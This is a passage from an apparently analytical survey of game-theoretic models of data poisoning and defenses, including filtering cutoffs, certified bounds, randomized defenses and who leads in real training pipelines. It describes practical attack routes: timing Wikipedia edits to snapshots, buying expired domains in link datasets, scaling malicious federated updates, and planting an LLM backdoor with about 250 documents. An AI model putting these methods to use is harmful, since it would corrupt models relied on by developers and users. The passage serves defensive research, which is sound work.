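In a prediction game, the learner can commit to a model because its training data are clean. When the training data may be poisoned, the learner can instead commit to a training rule, which might discard suspicious points, penalize large parameters or make some choices at random. Committing to fixed parameters would be pointless, because choosing them before the data arrive would stop the clean data from improving them as well as the poison from affecting them.

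If $T$ is the training rule, a learner who moves first solves

$$\min_T\ \max_{D_p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(D_v,\,T(D_{tr}\cup D_p)\big).$$

The attacker sees the learner's rule and chooses the poison that harms it most. The learner's best choice is therefore the rule for which this worst-case harm is smallest.

### What a cutoff saves and what it costs

The averaging example had 100 clean points and four poisoned ones. Discarding every point larger than 2 in size cut the worst added error from 0.148 to 0.006, because the attacker's best reply was to move its points from 10 to 2. The filter limits the harm this poison can do, even though it doesn't catch any of it.

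This cutoff removes no clean points, because none lies beyond 2. A cutoff of 1 may remove some, and the effect on the error depends on how many. Suppose five clean points lie at 2 and the other 95 at −0.105, so the average is still 0. The stricter filter deletes the five, and the estimate falls to −0.105 even if nobody attacks. That alone adds 0.011 to the error, almost twice as much as the worst attack under the looser cutoff. An attacker can push the estimate further down by placing four points at −1, which raises the added error to 0.020.

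If only one clean point lies at 2 and the other 99 at −0.020, the stricter cutoff helps more than it hurts. The worst attack adds 0.0034 under the stricter cutoff, compared with 0.0059 under the looser one. The best cutoff thus depends on the clean data, which the learner can't separate from the poison.

### A ceiling on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues analyzed commitments of this kind for classifiers. As described earlier, they bound the test loss by the highest training loss an attacker can force. To compute the bound, they take any model $w$ and a filter that lets through a set $\mathcal F$ of possible points, and define

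$$U(w)=\frac1n\,\mathcal L(D_{tr},w)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(w;x,y),$$

where $n$ is the number of clean points, $\mathcal L$ is the total loss on them and $\ell$ is the loss on one point. The second term assumes that all the poison sits wherever $w$ does worst. Training finds a model that fits the combined data at least as well as $w$ does, so no attack can push the training loss above $U(w)$, whichever $w$ one picks. The best ceiling is the lowest one. To find it, their algorithm repeatedly picks the permitted point with the highest loss and adjusts the model to fit that point and the clean data better. The points it picks along the way also form a candidate attack.

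They applied this to a filter that removes points too far from the center of their class, either in overall distance or along the line between the two centers. With a 30% budget and known centers, the upper bound on test error was 10% on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images in two classes. None of the attacks they tried on Dogfish or on the handwritten 1s and 7s raised the error above 4%.

The ceiling on training loss is proved for convex losses and fixed filters. Extending it to test error is approximate, because this assumes that the model doesn't overfit and that the filter removes no important clean points. The bound therefore leaves out the main drawback of a strict filter. In the averaging example with five clean points at 2, the ceiling on added error is 0.16 for the cutoff of 2 and 0.04 for the cutoff of 1. A learner who compared only these ceilings would choose the stricter cutoff,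 although its true worst case is more than three times as bad (0.020 against 0.006).

When the filter had to estimate the centers from poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets for budgets up to 5%. At a 30% budget, their attack raised the test error on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. The poison shifted the estimated center of its own class, which rotated the filter's boundaries and let in points that the original filter would have rejected. The proof that the attack comes close to the upper bound also fails here, because a blend of two attacks may fail the filter even when each attack passes it alone.

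They recommend using the bounds to compare defenses at the design stage, since computing the bounds requires clean data. The bounds don't cover neural networks, where an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

### Why a known cutoff attracts poison

When Steinhardt and colleagues let their algorithm place poison anywhere the filter allowed in the handwritten-digit data, most of it ended up around a single point on the filter's edge. An attacker who knows the cutoff knows how far out poison can go and still survive. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, where they simulated an attacker who edits a network of contacts to hide certain members. When the defender adapted, the attacker switched to less noticeable edits that still worked after the defense.

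If the learner knew where the poison was, it could tighten the cutoff slightly and remove all of it. When neither player sees the other's choice before choosing, there may be no stable pair of choices. The table shows this for the averaging example with one clean point at 2. The entries are the added error in ten-thousandths, which the attacker wants to raise and the learner wants to lower.

| | Poison at 2 | Poison at −1 |
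|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 2 | 59 | 15 |
| Cutoff at 1 | 4 | 34 |

If the learner uses the looser cutoff, the attacker prefers to put the poison at 2. The learner then prefers the stricter cutoff, against which the attacker prefers −1. But if the poison is at −1, the learner prefers the looser cutoff again, so in every cell one of the players wants to switch.

The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The learner picks its probabilities so that the attacker gains equally from both placements. If $q$ is the probability of the looser cutoff, this requires

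$$59q+4(1-q)=15q+34(1-q),$$

which gives $q\approx0.4$. By the same reasoning, the attacker puts the poison at 2 about 26% of the time. The expected added error is 26 ten-thousandths.

A learner who announces a single cutoff suffers damage of at least 34, so randomizing reduces the damage by about a quarter. The learner can publish the probabilities, as long as the attacker has to place the poison before finding out which cutoff was drawn. An attacker who had to place the poison in full view would choose −1 and cause damage of only 15. Because the game is zero-sum, moving first with a single visible choice is a disadvantage for either player. The minimax theorem shows that this disadvantage disappears in finite zero-sum games if the first mover may randomize.

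Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this game with a continuous range of cutoffs. The learner picks a radius around the center of the data and discards everything outside it. The attacker gains more from poison farther out, if it survives the filter, and the learner is penalized for every clean point it removes. They announce a proof that no pure equilibrium exists, but they formally state only that one is "very unlikely". The exception occurs when the smallest radius at which poison does harm equals the radius below which stricter filtering stops being worthwhile. To show that a mixed equilibrium exists, they use a general theorem about games with discontinuous payoffs and assume that the penalty for filtering varies smoothly.

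In equilibrium, the harm from a poisoned point multiplied by its chance of surviving the filter must be the same at every radius the learner uses. Their algorithm starts from a few radii, computes the probabilities that satisfy this condition, and adjusts the radii to lower the learner's expected loss. They tested it on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. The table's first column shows the percentage of the data that each filter removed.

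| Filters | Probabilities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

Both mixtures did better than every fixed filter they tried, and using more than three radii made little difference.

The two mixtures are hard to reconcile, however. The equilibrium condition implies that poison at the edge of the 15.7% filter should do 51% as much harm as poison at the edge of the 5.8% filter. At the edge of the 16.3% filter, it should do only 33% as much. Harm would have to fall by about a third between two nearly identical filters, so at least one of the mixtures is probably not an equilibrium. The model also assumes that poison barely moves the center of the data, which is a strong assumption when a fifth of the data is poisoned.

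Any filtering game needs a penalty for removing clean data. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory, proves that an equilibrium exists in which the defender commits to a detection threshold. But the objective in the proof counts only the attacker's success, so the defender can choose the strictest threshold allowed without any penalty for blocking legitimate entries.

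### Regularization as the learner's move

A learner can also weaken poison without deleting anything. Regularization adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss, so that a few extreme points have less influence on the model. In the averaging example, a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ changes the estimate to

$$w_*=\frac{\text{sum of all points}}{104+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=104$, four points at 10 move the estimate to only 0.192, and the added error falls from 0.148 to 0.037. The penalty does no harm here because the true mean happens to be 0. If the true mean were 1, the same penalty would lower the clean-data estimate to 0.49.

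Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, point out that earlier attack studies kept $\lambda$ constant however much poison the attacker added, which makes learners look more fragile than they are. Their learner has a small set of trusted data, $D_v$, and chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker knows this and tries to raise the same loss:

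$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p}\ \mathcal L(D_v,w_*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_*\in\arg\min_w\ \mathcal L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\lambda,w).$$

They tested this on logistic regression and neural networks with several image datasets. A fixed $\lambda$ that was too high lowered accuracy when there was no attack, and one that was too low left the model vulnerable. The $\lambda$ chosen with trusted data rose with the amount of poison and worked well with or without an attack. The learner therefore does better if it commits to a method for choosing $\lambda$ rather than to a fixed value. In the neural networks, the attack affected the later layers more than the earlier ones, and using a different $\lambda$ for each layer helped.

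These are experimental findings. The problem is NP-hard, and the algorithm adjusts the poison and $\lambda$ by gradient steps, so it may find only a local optimum.

The approach also depends on the trusted data. Choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training set into parts for training and testing, does not give this protection, because every part may contain poison. Koh and colleagues observe that effective defenses usually need extra information such as trusted data, and are especially vulnerable if an attacker corrupts it.

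A learner can also simulate attacks during training. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, train an SVM this way. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the training points that most influence the current model's decision boundary and flips the labels of a random half of them. The learner then takes one training step on the altered data. The paper describes the model as the leader in a Stackelberg game. But flipping labels after training couldn't harm a finished model, so the simulated attacker is best understood as part of the training rule.

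They prove that training converges to the equilibrium if it starts close enough. The proof relies on the attacker flipping the same labels whenever the model is near the equilibrium, but the algorithm picks them at random, so it's unclear how much of the guarantee applies to the algorithm. In a test on artificial data with 25% of the labels flipped, the method's final accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary SVM. On film reviews with 40% flipped, it reached 86.4%, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model they trained directly on the same labels. Most of that gain came from using an SVM, since an ordinary SVM on features from RoBERTa reached 85.8%.

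### When attacking and defending cost something

In the models so far, the attack always happens. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) let both players choose whether to act. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of raw data. Here, vehicles train a model to recognize false safety messages. The attacker alters genuine messages in some vehicles' training data to resemble false ones but keeps the label "genuine", so the model learns to accept false messages with the same features.

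Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without a defense and $r_D$ its success rate with one. Attacking costs $c_A$ and defending costs $c_D$. The payoffs, with the learner's first, are:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | $-r_D-c_D,\ \ r_D-c_A$ | $-c_D,\ \ 0$ |
| Don't defend | $-r_A,\ \ r_A-c_A$ | $0,\ \ 0$ |

Apart from borderline cases, the costs determine the equilibrium:

- If attacking costs more than $r_A$, nobody attacks and nobody defends.
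- If attacking costs less than $r_A$ and defending costs more than it saves, $r_A-r_D$, the attacker attacks and the learner doesn't defend.
- If attacking costs less than $r_D$ and defending costs less than it saves, the attacker attacks and the learner defends.
- If $c_A$ lies between $r_D$ and $r_A$ and defending costs less than it saves, both players randomize.

In the mixed equilibrium, the probabilities of attack and defense are

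$$p_A=\frac{c_D}{r_A-r_D},\qquad p_D=\frac{r_A-c_A}{r_A-r_D}.$$

Suppose that $r_A=0.8$, $r_D=0.2$, $c_A=0.4$ and $c_D=0.15$. The attacker then attacks a quarter of the time, the learner defends two thirds of the time, and the learner's expected loss is 0.20. Raising the attack cost $c_A$ would make the learner defend less often, but it would not make attacks rarer, because $p_A$ doesn't depend on $c_A$.

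Sagduyu and colleagues have the players choose simultaneously, but the learner would do better by moving first. If it commits to defending slightly more than two thirds of the time, attacking has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker doesn't attack. The learner then loses only what it spends on defense, about 0.10, which is half its loss in the simultaneous game. Moving first is an advantage here because the game isn't zero-sum, and deterring an attack helps the learner more than it hurts the attacker. In the filtering game, randomizing only removed the disadvantage of moving first.

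The equilibrium formulas are proved, but the success rates come from simulations in which the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. One sign the defense looks for is a group of nearly identical messages, which appears because the attack writes the same values into every message it alters. An attacker who knew this could vary the values, and the true $r_D$ might then be much higher.

### Repeated rounds

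Many learners collect data in rounds and can respond in each round to what they saw in the last. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a collector who trims extreme values in each round and an attacker who knows where the collector trimmed in the previous one. Both can play soft or hard. For illustration, suppose soft poison does the collector 2 units of harm and hard poison does 10, while soft trimming does 1 unit of harm by discarding clean data and hard trimming does 8 but removes all the poison. In a single round, the attacker gains most from hard poison if the collector trims softly, and the collector's best reply to hard poison is to trim hard. The collector then loses 8 and the attacker gains nothing. If both played soft, the collector would lose only 3 and the attacker would gain 2.

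Repetition can sustain the better outcome if the collector threatens to trim hard from then on after any hard attack. Fu and colleagues call this rule Tit-for-tat, though the punishment is permanent. The difficulty is that honest data vary too, so the collector may not recognize a hard attack. Let $g$ be the attacker's gain per round from breaking the arrangement and $g-\delta$ its gain from complying. Each round counts $d$ times as much as the one before, and $p$ is the chance that a violation goes unnoticed. Complying forever is worth $(g-\delta)/(1-d)$, and violating until caught is worth $g/(1-dp)$. The attacker therefore complies if

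$$\delta<\frac{d(1-p)}{1-dp}\,g.$$

With $d=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, the attacker will give up to 82% of $g$ to keep the arrangement going. With $p=0.9$, the limit is 47%. The attacker never complies if the collector always misses violations.

This condition follows from the players' payoffs, but much of the paper's other theory does not. Fu and colleagues assume, as an axiom, that the game obeys the principle of least action from physics. From this they derive that the players' payoffs oscillate under Elastic, a more forgiving rule that adjusts the trimming a little after each round. Nothing in the game implies that rational players would behave this way.

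The experiments used scripted attackers. Accuracy differed little between defenses on a dataset of 600 examples with an attack ratio of 0.4. An SVM reached 95.5% without trimming, 94.9% and 95.1% with fixed trimming, 96.1% with Tit-for-tat, and 95.6% and 95.7% with two versions of Elastic. Fu and colleagues report that under Elastic, poison made up 14.4% of the data left after trimming when the attacker followed the equilibrium and 22.7% when it deviated completely. These figures suggest the opposite of their conclusion that an attacker gains most by following the equilibrium.

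*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) presents a way to compute worst-case bounds for an attacker who watches the learning algorithm and adapts the poison during training. The method avoids assumptions about how the attacker will behave. The bounds cover mean estimation and linear classifiers, with regularization or added random noise as the defense.

### When the attacker controls what the learner knows

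The learner has to know the attacker's payoffs to deter an attack or sustain an arrangement. It can try to infer them from past attacks, but the attacker can choose those attacks to mislead the learner. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a follower who does this by behaving as if it had different payoffs.

In a version of their example, the leader chooses A or B and the follower chooses X or Y. The leader gets 1 for A and X, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets 1 from X if the leader plays B and 0 if the leader plays A, while Y always gives it 0.1. The leader's best commitment is to play A 90% of the time. X is then worth 0.1 to the follower, the same as Y, and the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor. The leader gets 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower instead acts as if Y were worth 0.99, the leader concludes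 that it can play A only 1% of the time to get the follower to choose X. The leader then gets 0.01 and the follower 0.99.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that in any finite game, the follower can use false payoffs to steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and that the follower can compute these payoffs efficiently. The maximin value is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. Deception can therefore eliminate all the leader's gain from predicting the follower, but it can't push the leader below that value. This is an argument for training rules based on minimax damage bounds, which don't depend on the attacker's aims.

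In the deterrence example, the learner defends two thirds of the time because it believes an attack costs 0.4. An attacker whose true cost was 0.2 could create that belief by not attacking whenever the chance of defense was above two thirds. Once the learner had committed to defending two thirds of the time, each attack would gain the attacker 0.2 on average.

The theorem doesn't cover this case exactly. In the theorem, the follower keeps up the pretense even after the leader has committed. This attacker drops it, and a learner who kept watching could respond. The theorem's follower also loses nothing by misleading the leader, whereas a poisoner who holds back gives up the damage it could have done in the meantime.

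## Who really moves first in a training pipeline

The poisoning game assumes that the attacker leads, and the prediction game assumes that the learner does. A Stackelberg leader has to make a move that it can't revise and that the other player can see before replying, while acting earlier in time hardly matters by itself. Whether either assumption fits a real training pipeline therefore depends on whether the supposed leader's move is final and visible in this way.

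Suppose an attacker puts up a poisoned web page in January, a company announces in March how it will filter its training data, and the company's crawler copies the page in June. The attacker acted earlier, but if it can still rewrite the page in April, it can respond to the announcement, and the company is the leader as long as it sticks to the filter it announced. If the company instead keeps its filter secret and chooses it before looking at the data, neither side can respond to the other, so the game is simultaneous even though they act on different dates.

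The learner moves more than once. It chooses a training rule, and after the attacker plants its poison, it trains on the combined data to produce parameters. The attacker therefore moves before the parameters exist but usually after the learner has chosen a rule. The attack of Lu and colleagues depends on this order. Their attacker is called the leader, but it has to know the learner's model and training procedure, so the learner must already have chosen them. The learner still isn't a leader in the strategic sense, because it chose its rule without considering how an attacker would respond.

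In their spam game, Benfield and colleagues have the learner move first because it is likely to make its classifier public. If the classifier were not published and the spammer had no way to probe it, the spammer would have nothing to respond to.

The learner most clearly moves first when it makes a public promise. Pawlick and Zhu (2016), in *Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data Obfuscation*, model a company that tracks its users. The company announces how much random noise it will add to their data to protect their privacy, and each user then decides how much more to add. Each user gets the full privacy benefit of their own noise, but the resulting loss of accuracy is spread over everyone, so users add a lot. The company can reduce the total damage by adding some noise itself. If obfuscation tools have a fixed cost, this may even persuade users not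 to use them. Users have to believe the promise, though, because they can't see whether the company keeps it.

### The disclosure objection

Brückner and Scheffer object to games in which the adversary leads. The follower sees the leader's move, so the adversary would reveal how future data will differ from current data before the learner commits to a model. The learner would then only have to solve a simple optimization problem, training on the changed data. This objection is convincing for evasion, because a spammer who announced next month's disguises would give the filter's owner time to prepare for them.

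Poisoning reveals much less, because the learner sees only the combined dataset. In the averaging example, it sees 104 numbers, four of which are 10, and it can't tell whether an attacker put them there. If they are poison, the best estimate is 0. If they are genuine, it is 0.385. A learner who thinks they are poison with probability $p$ minimizes its expected squared error by choosing

$$w=(1-p)\times 0.385.$$

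With $p=0.5$ the estimate is 0.192, and if the points are poison, they add a quarter of the error they would add under plain averaging. The plain average is the estimate for $p=0$, so ordinary training is a best reply only for a learner who is certain that nobody is attacking. Most learners have not made that judgment. They run the same procedure on any data they receive. This makes their reply mechanical rather than strategic, so the attacker can predict it.

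A suspicious learner would also change the attacker's behavior. Points at 10 are conspicuous, so the attacker would choose less extreme ones that the learner is more likely to accept, and the two would be back in the filtering game.

The objection does hold when the attacker discloses the alteration itself, as with the public release of the photo-protection tools Fawkes and LowKey.

### When the attacker gains by waiting

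In a zero-sum game, the attacker never loses by moving second. Let $V(x,w)$ be a loss that the attacker wants to raise through its action $x$ and the learner wants to lower through its action $w$. For any pair of actions,

$$\min_{w'}V(x,w')\ \le\ V(x,w)\ \le\ \max_{x'}V(x',w).$$

The left side is the loss if the attacker commits to $x$ and the learner replies as well as it can. The right side is the loss if the learner commits to $w$ and the attacker replies. Since this holds for every $x$ and every $w$, even the attacker's best commitment can't give it more than the learner's best commitment would:

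$$\max_x\min_w V(x,w)\ \le\ \min_w\max_x V(x,w).$$

The attacker gets the left side by leading and the right side by following. (The argument assumes that these maxima and minima exist and that both players find them.)

The proof assumes that the learner's reply minimizes the same loss that the attacker maximizes, so it fails when the players have separate objectives. In the poisoning game, the learner minimizes its training loss, and the parameters that do so can be bad on clean data, which is why the attacker can gain by moving first. In the averaging example, an attacker who moves first puts its points at 10 and adds 0.148 to the error on clean data. If the learner could commit to an estimate of 0 beforehand, no poison would change it and the added error would be 0.

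In practice, the learner usually commits to a training rule instead of parameters. If both sides care only about the final loss on clean data, the game is again zero-sum and the inequality applies, so seeing the rule before choosing the poison can only help the attacker. The attacker therefore wants to move after the learner chooses its rule but before training produces the parameters, which is when it moves in a typical pipeline.

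### The reversed-order test

Lu and colleagues compared the two orders on MNIST with 3% poison. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Attacker leads | Learner leads |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 |

Having the learner move before the attacker reduced the damage by 8%, 29% and 58%. The paper concludes that a model would be more robust, even without a defense, if the learner acted one step ahead of the attacker.

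Following this advice requires knowing what the leading learner did in the test, which the paper doesn't describe beyond stating that the reversed case is analogous. Lu repeats the comparison in the 2025 thesis with the same numbers and no further definition. The README for the released code, *TGDA Attack*, describes scripts for pretraining, attacking and testing, but doesn't mention a run with the order reversed.

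The learner must have trained on the poison at some point, which rules out the most literal reading. If it had fixed its parameters before the poison arrived, the poison could not have changed them, and all three drops would be zero.

The players may also have swapped update rules, so that the learner followed the total gradient and the attacker followed its ordinary gradient. The attacker's ordinary gradient is zero, because the poisoned points affect the validation loss only through the model. The generator would therefore have stayed as it was after pretraining and produced near-copies of clean images, which should do almost no harm. In the test where the simulated learner never responded to the poison, for instance, the drops were only 0.05 and 0.02 points.

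Having the learner take its steps before the attacker's in each round, instead of after them, would change only the start and end of the alternating sequence over 200 rounds. If this was the only change, it is hard to see how it could have more than halved the damage to the convolutional network, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.01 points.

Some other procedure must have produced the figures, but the paper, thesis and README don't identify it. If the usual testing stage followed, a new learner trained from scratch on the finished poison for both columns, so the learner moved last both times and only the method of making the poison differed. The test is therefore evidence that one variant of the algorithm makes weaker poison, but not good evidence that real learners can protect themselves by moving first.

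Lu and colleagues also write that both orders are realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning. But awareness doesn't change the sequence of events. A learner that expects poison still has to collect the data before training on them, but it can change its training rule in advance.

### Five pipelines

Real pipelines differ in who can still revise a move and in what each side can see:

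| Pipeline | Who can still revise | What each side sees |
|---|---|---|
| One-time web crawl | The learner, by filtering or retraining | The learner sees the mixed data; the attacker sees any published training rule |
| Dataset of links | The attacker, until each download | The attacker sees the list of links; the learner sees what it downloads |
| Periodic retraining | Both | The attacker can probe each model; the learner sees new data |
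| Federated learning | Both, every round | The attacker sees the shared model; the server sees model updates |
| Secret training rule | The learner, until it trains | The attacker has to guess the rule; the learner sees the mixed data |

The one-time crawl is closest to the game in which the attacker leads. After the crawler copies a page, changes to the original don't affect the copy. As with unlearnable photographs, the attacker moves once, and the learner can then keep the data and wait for better methods.

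Some poisoning attacks depend on exact timing. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, so an edit made at a random time would probably achieve nothing. But the snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Taking snapshots in an unpredictable order makes this harder, and so does waiting long enough for corrections to arrive.

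Datasets distributed as lists of links reverse the order of moves in a one-time crawl. The compilers commit to a list of addresses, but the images at those addresses can change before a learner downloads them. An attacker who buys expired domains on the list, as Carlini and colleagues describe, can therefore move long after the compilers have checked the data. The attacker can also change the images between downloads, so two learners who use the same list may train on different poison.

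The compilers can remove this option by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The learner then discards any file that doesn't match, including images that a website has innocently resized or compressed again. Hashes don't protect against poison that was already there when the compilers made the list. In the game, a dataset of links with hashes is equivalent to a one-time crawl.

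In federated learning, each device sees the current shared model before it sends an update to the server. A malicious device is therefore a follower when it responds to the current model and a leader when its update shapes the next one. It can inspect the new model each round and adjust its attack, whereas an attacker who poisons web-crawled data has to predict an entire training run.

Suppose ten devices train a model together and the server averages their updates. Nine honest devices each propose raising a parameter by 1. A malicious device that wants the parameter to fall by 1 can send −19, since $(9-19)/10=-1$. If the server had committed to cutting every update to a size of at most 1, that −19 would be cut to −1, and the parameter would still rise by 0.8. An attacker who can alter a device's data but not its software can send only updates that training on some dataset would produce.

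If the learner keeps its training rule secret, the attacker can't see what it is responding to. The inequality above implies that secrecy can't hurt the learner if the two sides are competing only over loss on clean data. How much it helps depends on how well the attacker guesses the rule. Going by the transfer tests of Lu and colleagues, a learner who secretly used the three-layer network would avoid 92% of the damage if the attacker expected logistic regression, but only 2% if the attacker expected a convolutional network.

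Secrecy also has a disadvantage when the players' interests partly overlap. A learner can't deter an attack with a defense that nobody knows about, and the company that tracks its users can't persuade them to add less noise unless it announces how much noise it adds itself.

### How update speed decides who leads

When both sides keep revising their strategies, neither commits permanently. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play then depends on how often each side updates. They study people who change their own features to get a better decision from a model, which is closer to a prediction game than to poisoning, but their argument about update frequency is general.

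An invented spam game shows how it works. A learner chooses a strictness $w$ between 0 and 1, the share of spam its filter blocks, and a spammer chooses an amount of spam $x$. The amount delivered is $x(1-w)$. The spammer wants this to be large but pays $x^2/2$ to send the messages. The learner wants it to be small but pays $w^2$ for the legitimate mail that a strict filter blocks:

$$\text{spammer's gain}=x(1-w)-\tfrac12x^2,\qquad \text{learner's loss}=x(1-w)+w^2.$$

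The spammer's best response is $x=1-w$ and the learner's is $w=x/2$. The three orders of play lead to these results:

| Order | Strictness | Spam | Learner's loss | Spammer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Simultaneous | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.556 | 0.222 |
| Spammer leads | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.438 | 0.250 |

Suppose the learner retrains every day and the spammer plans a new campaign once a year. By the time the spammer counts its profits, the filter has settled at $x/2$. A spammer who tries different amounts from year to year will find that 0.5, the leader's choice, is the most profitable. The slower player also ends up as the leader if the learner updates once a year and the spammer every day. The learner then sees the results of each choice after the spammer has adapted, and it will find that a strictness of 0.5 gives it the lowest loss.

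Zrnic and colleagues show that a decision-maker that updates faster than the people it judges can become the follower in this way. They also find that both sides can be better off when this happens. This is the case in the table, where the learner's loss is lowest and the spammer's gain is highest when the spammer leads. A decision-maker that can choose its own speed can determine which side leads.

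A player that updates slowly is a leader only if it also learns from the whole consequence of its choice, including the other side's reaction. A learner that retrains once a year by fitting last year's mail doesn't do this. If it starts with no filter, its strictness goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and eventually settles at one third, the result of the simultaneous game.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey research on models that change the data they later meet. They distinguish two goals for such a model. Let $D(w)$ be the data that appear after the learner deploys the model $w$. Then

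$$w_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_w \mathrm{Risk}\big(w,\,D(w_{\text{stable}})\big),\qquad w_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_w \mathrm{Risk}\big(w,\,D(w)\big),$$

where the risk is the model's average loss. A stable model is the best one for the data it has itself brought about, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model does best once its effect on the data is included, which is what a Stackelberg leader aims for. In the spam game, the stable strictness is 1/3, with a loss of 0.556, and the optimal one is 1/2, with a loss of 0.500.

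Repeated retraining can find a stable model if the loss and the way the data changes in response to the model are sufficiently well behaved. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is also easy to check, because the learner needs only the data that the model produced. To confirm that a model is optimal, the learner would also have to know how the data would change under every other model. This may be why learners who retrain regularly often behave like players in a simultaneous game, even though their models are in public use.

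The standard version of this theory also assumes that the environment has no memory, so its response depends only on the current model. This assumption fails when a learner adds new data to old, because last year's poison stays in the training set however often the learner retrains. Retraining faster helps only if the learner can also find and delete the old poison. Trying to remove its influence from a finished model is a poor substitute, as Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*.

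### What a real attacker knows and how much it can add

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker builds the poison from the learner's own clean training data, so the learner holds the original of every altered image. That access is realistic if the learner uses a public dataset such as CIFAR-10. With a private dataset, the attacker would need to find similar data elsewhere. The transfer tests changed the learner's model but not the data used to build the poison, so they don't measure how effective the attack would remain with substitute data.

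The altered copies may also be a weakness. Learners who collect data from the web often remove near-duplicates, and this might also remove poison that closely resembles clean images in the same dataset.

The attacker's assumed budget is harder to justify than its assumed knowledge. Most experiments fix ε, so the attacker adds more poison whenever the learner has more clean data. But someone who controls 1,000 web pages still controls 1,000 after the learner doubles its crawl. To reach ε = 0.03 on a collection of 400 million images, an attacker would have to plant 12 million, about 300 times as many as Carlini and colleagues estimate $60 would buy.

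The goal of an attack determines whether a fixed number of poisoned examples loses its effect as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more data for larger models. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents worked similarly well at every size, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Because the attack worked even when the poisoned share of the data, ε, was much smaller, ε is the wrong measure of its difficulty.

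A likely reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger. Adding more clean text gives the model hardly any examples of what should follow the trigger, so it does little to counteract the poison.

An indiscriminate attack has to change how the model treats ordinary inputs, and each additional clean example weakens it. In the averaging example, four points at 10 move the estimate by 0.385 when there are 100 clean points but by only 0.004 when there are 10,000. The attacker would then need 400 points to restore the original effect. The condition behind Gradient Canceling also depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean data, because the poison has to offset the average gradient of the clean data.

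A budget proportional to the dataset is therefore a reasonable measure of what an indiscriminate attack requires, but it poorly describes how much data an attacker can poison. Souly and colleagues' result makes small backdoor attacks on very large datasets look more practical than a fixed percentage would suggest, but it doesn't show that a few hundred documents could lower a large model's overall accuracy.
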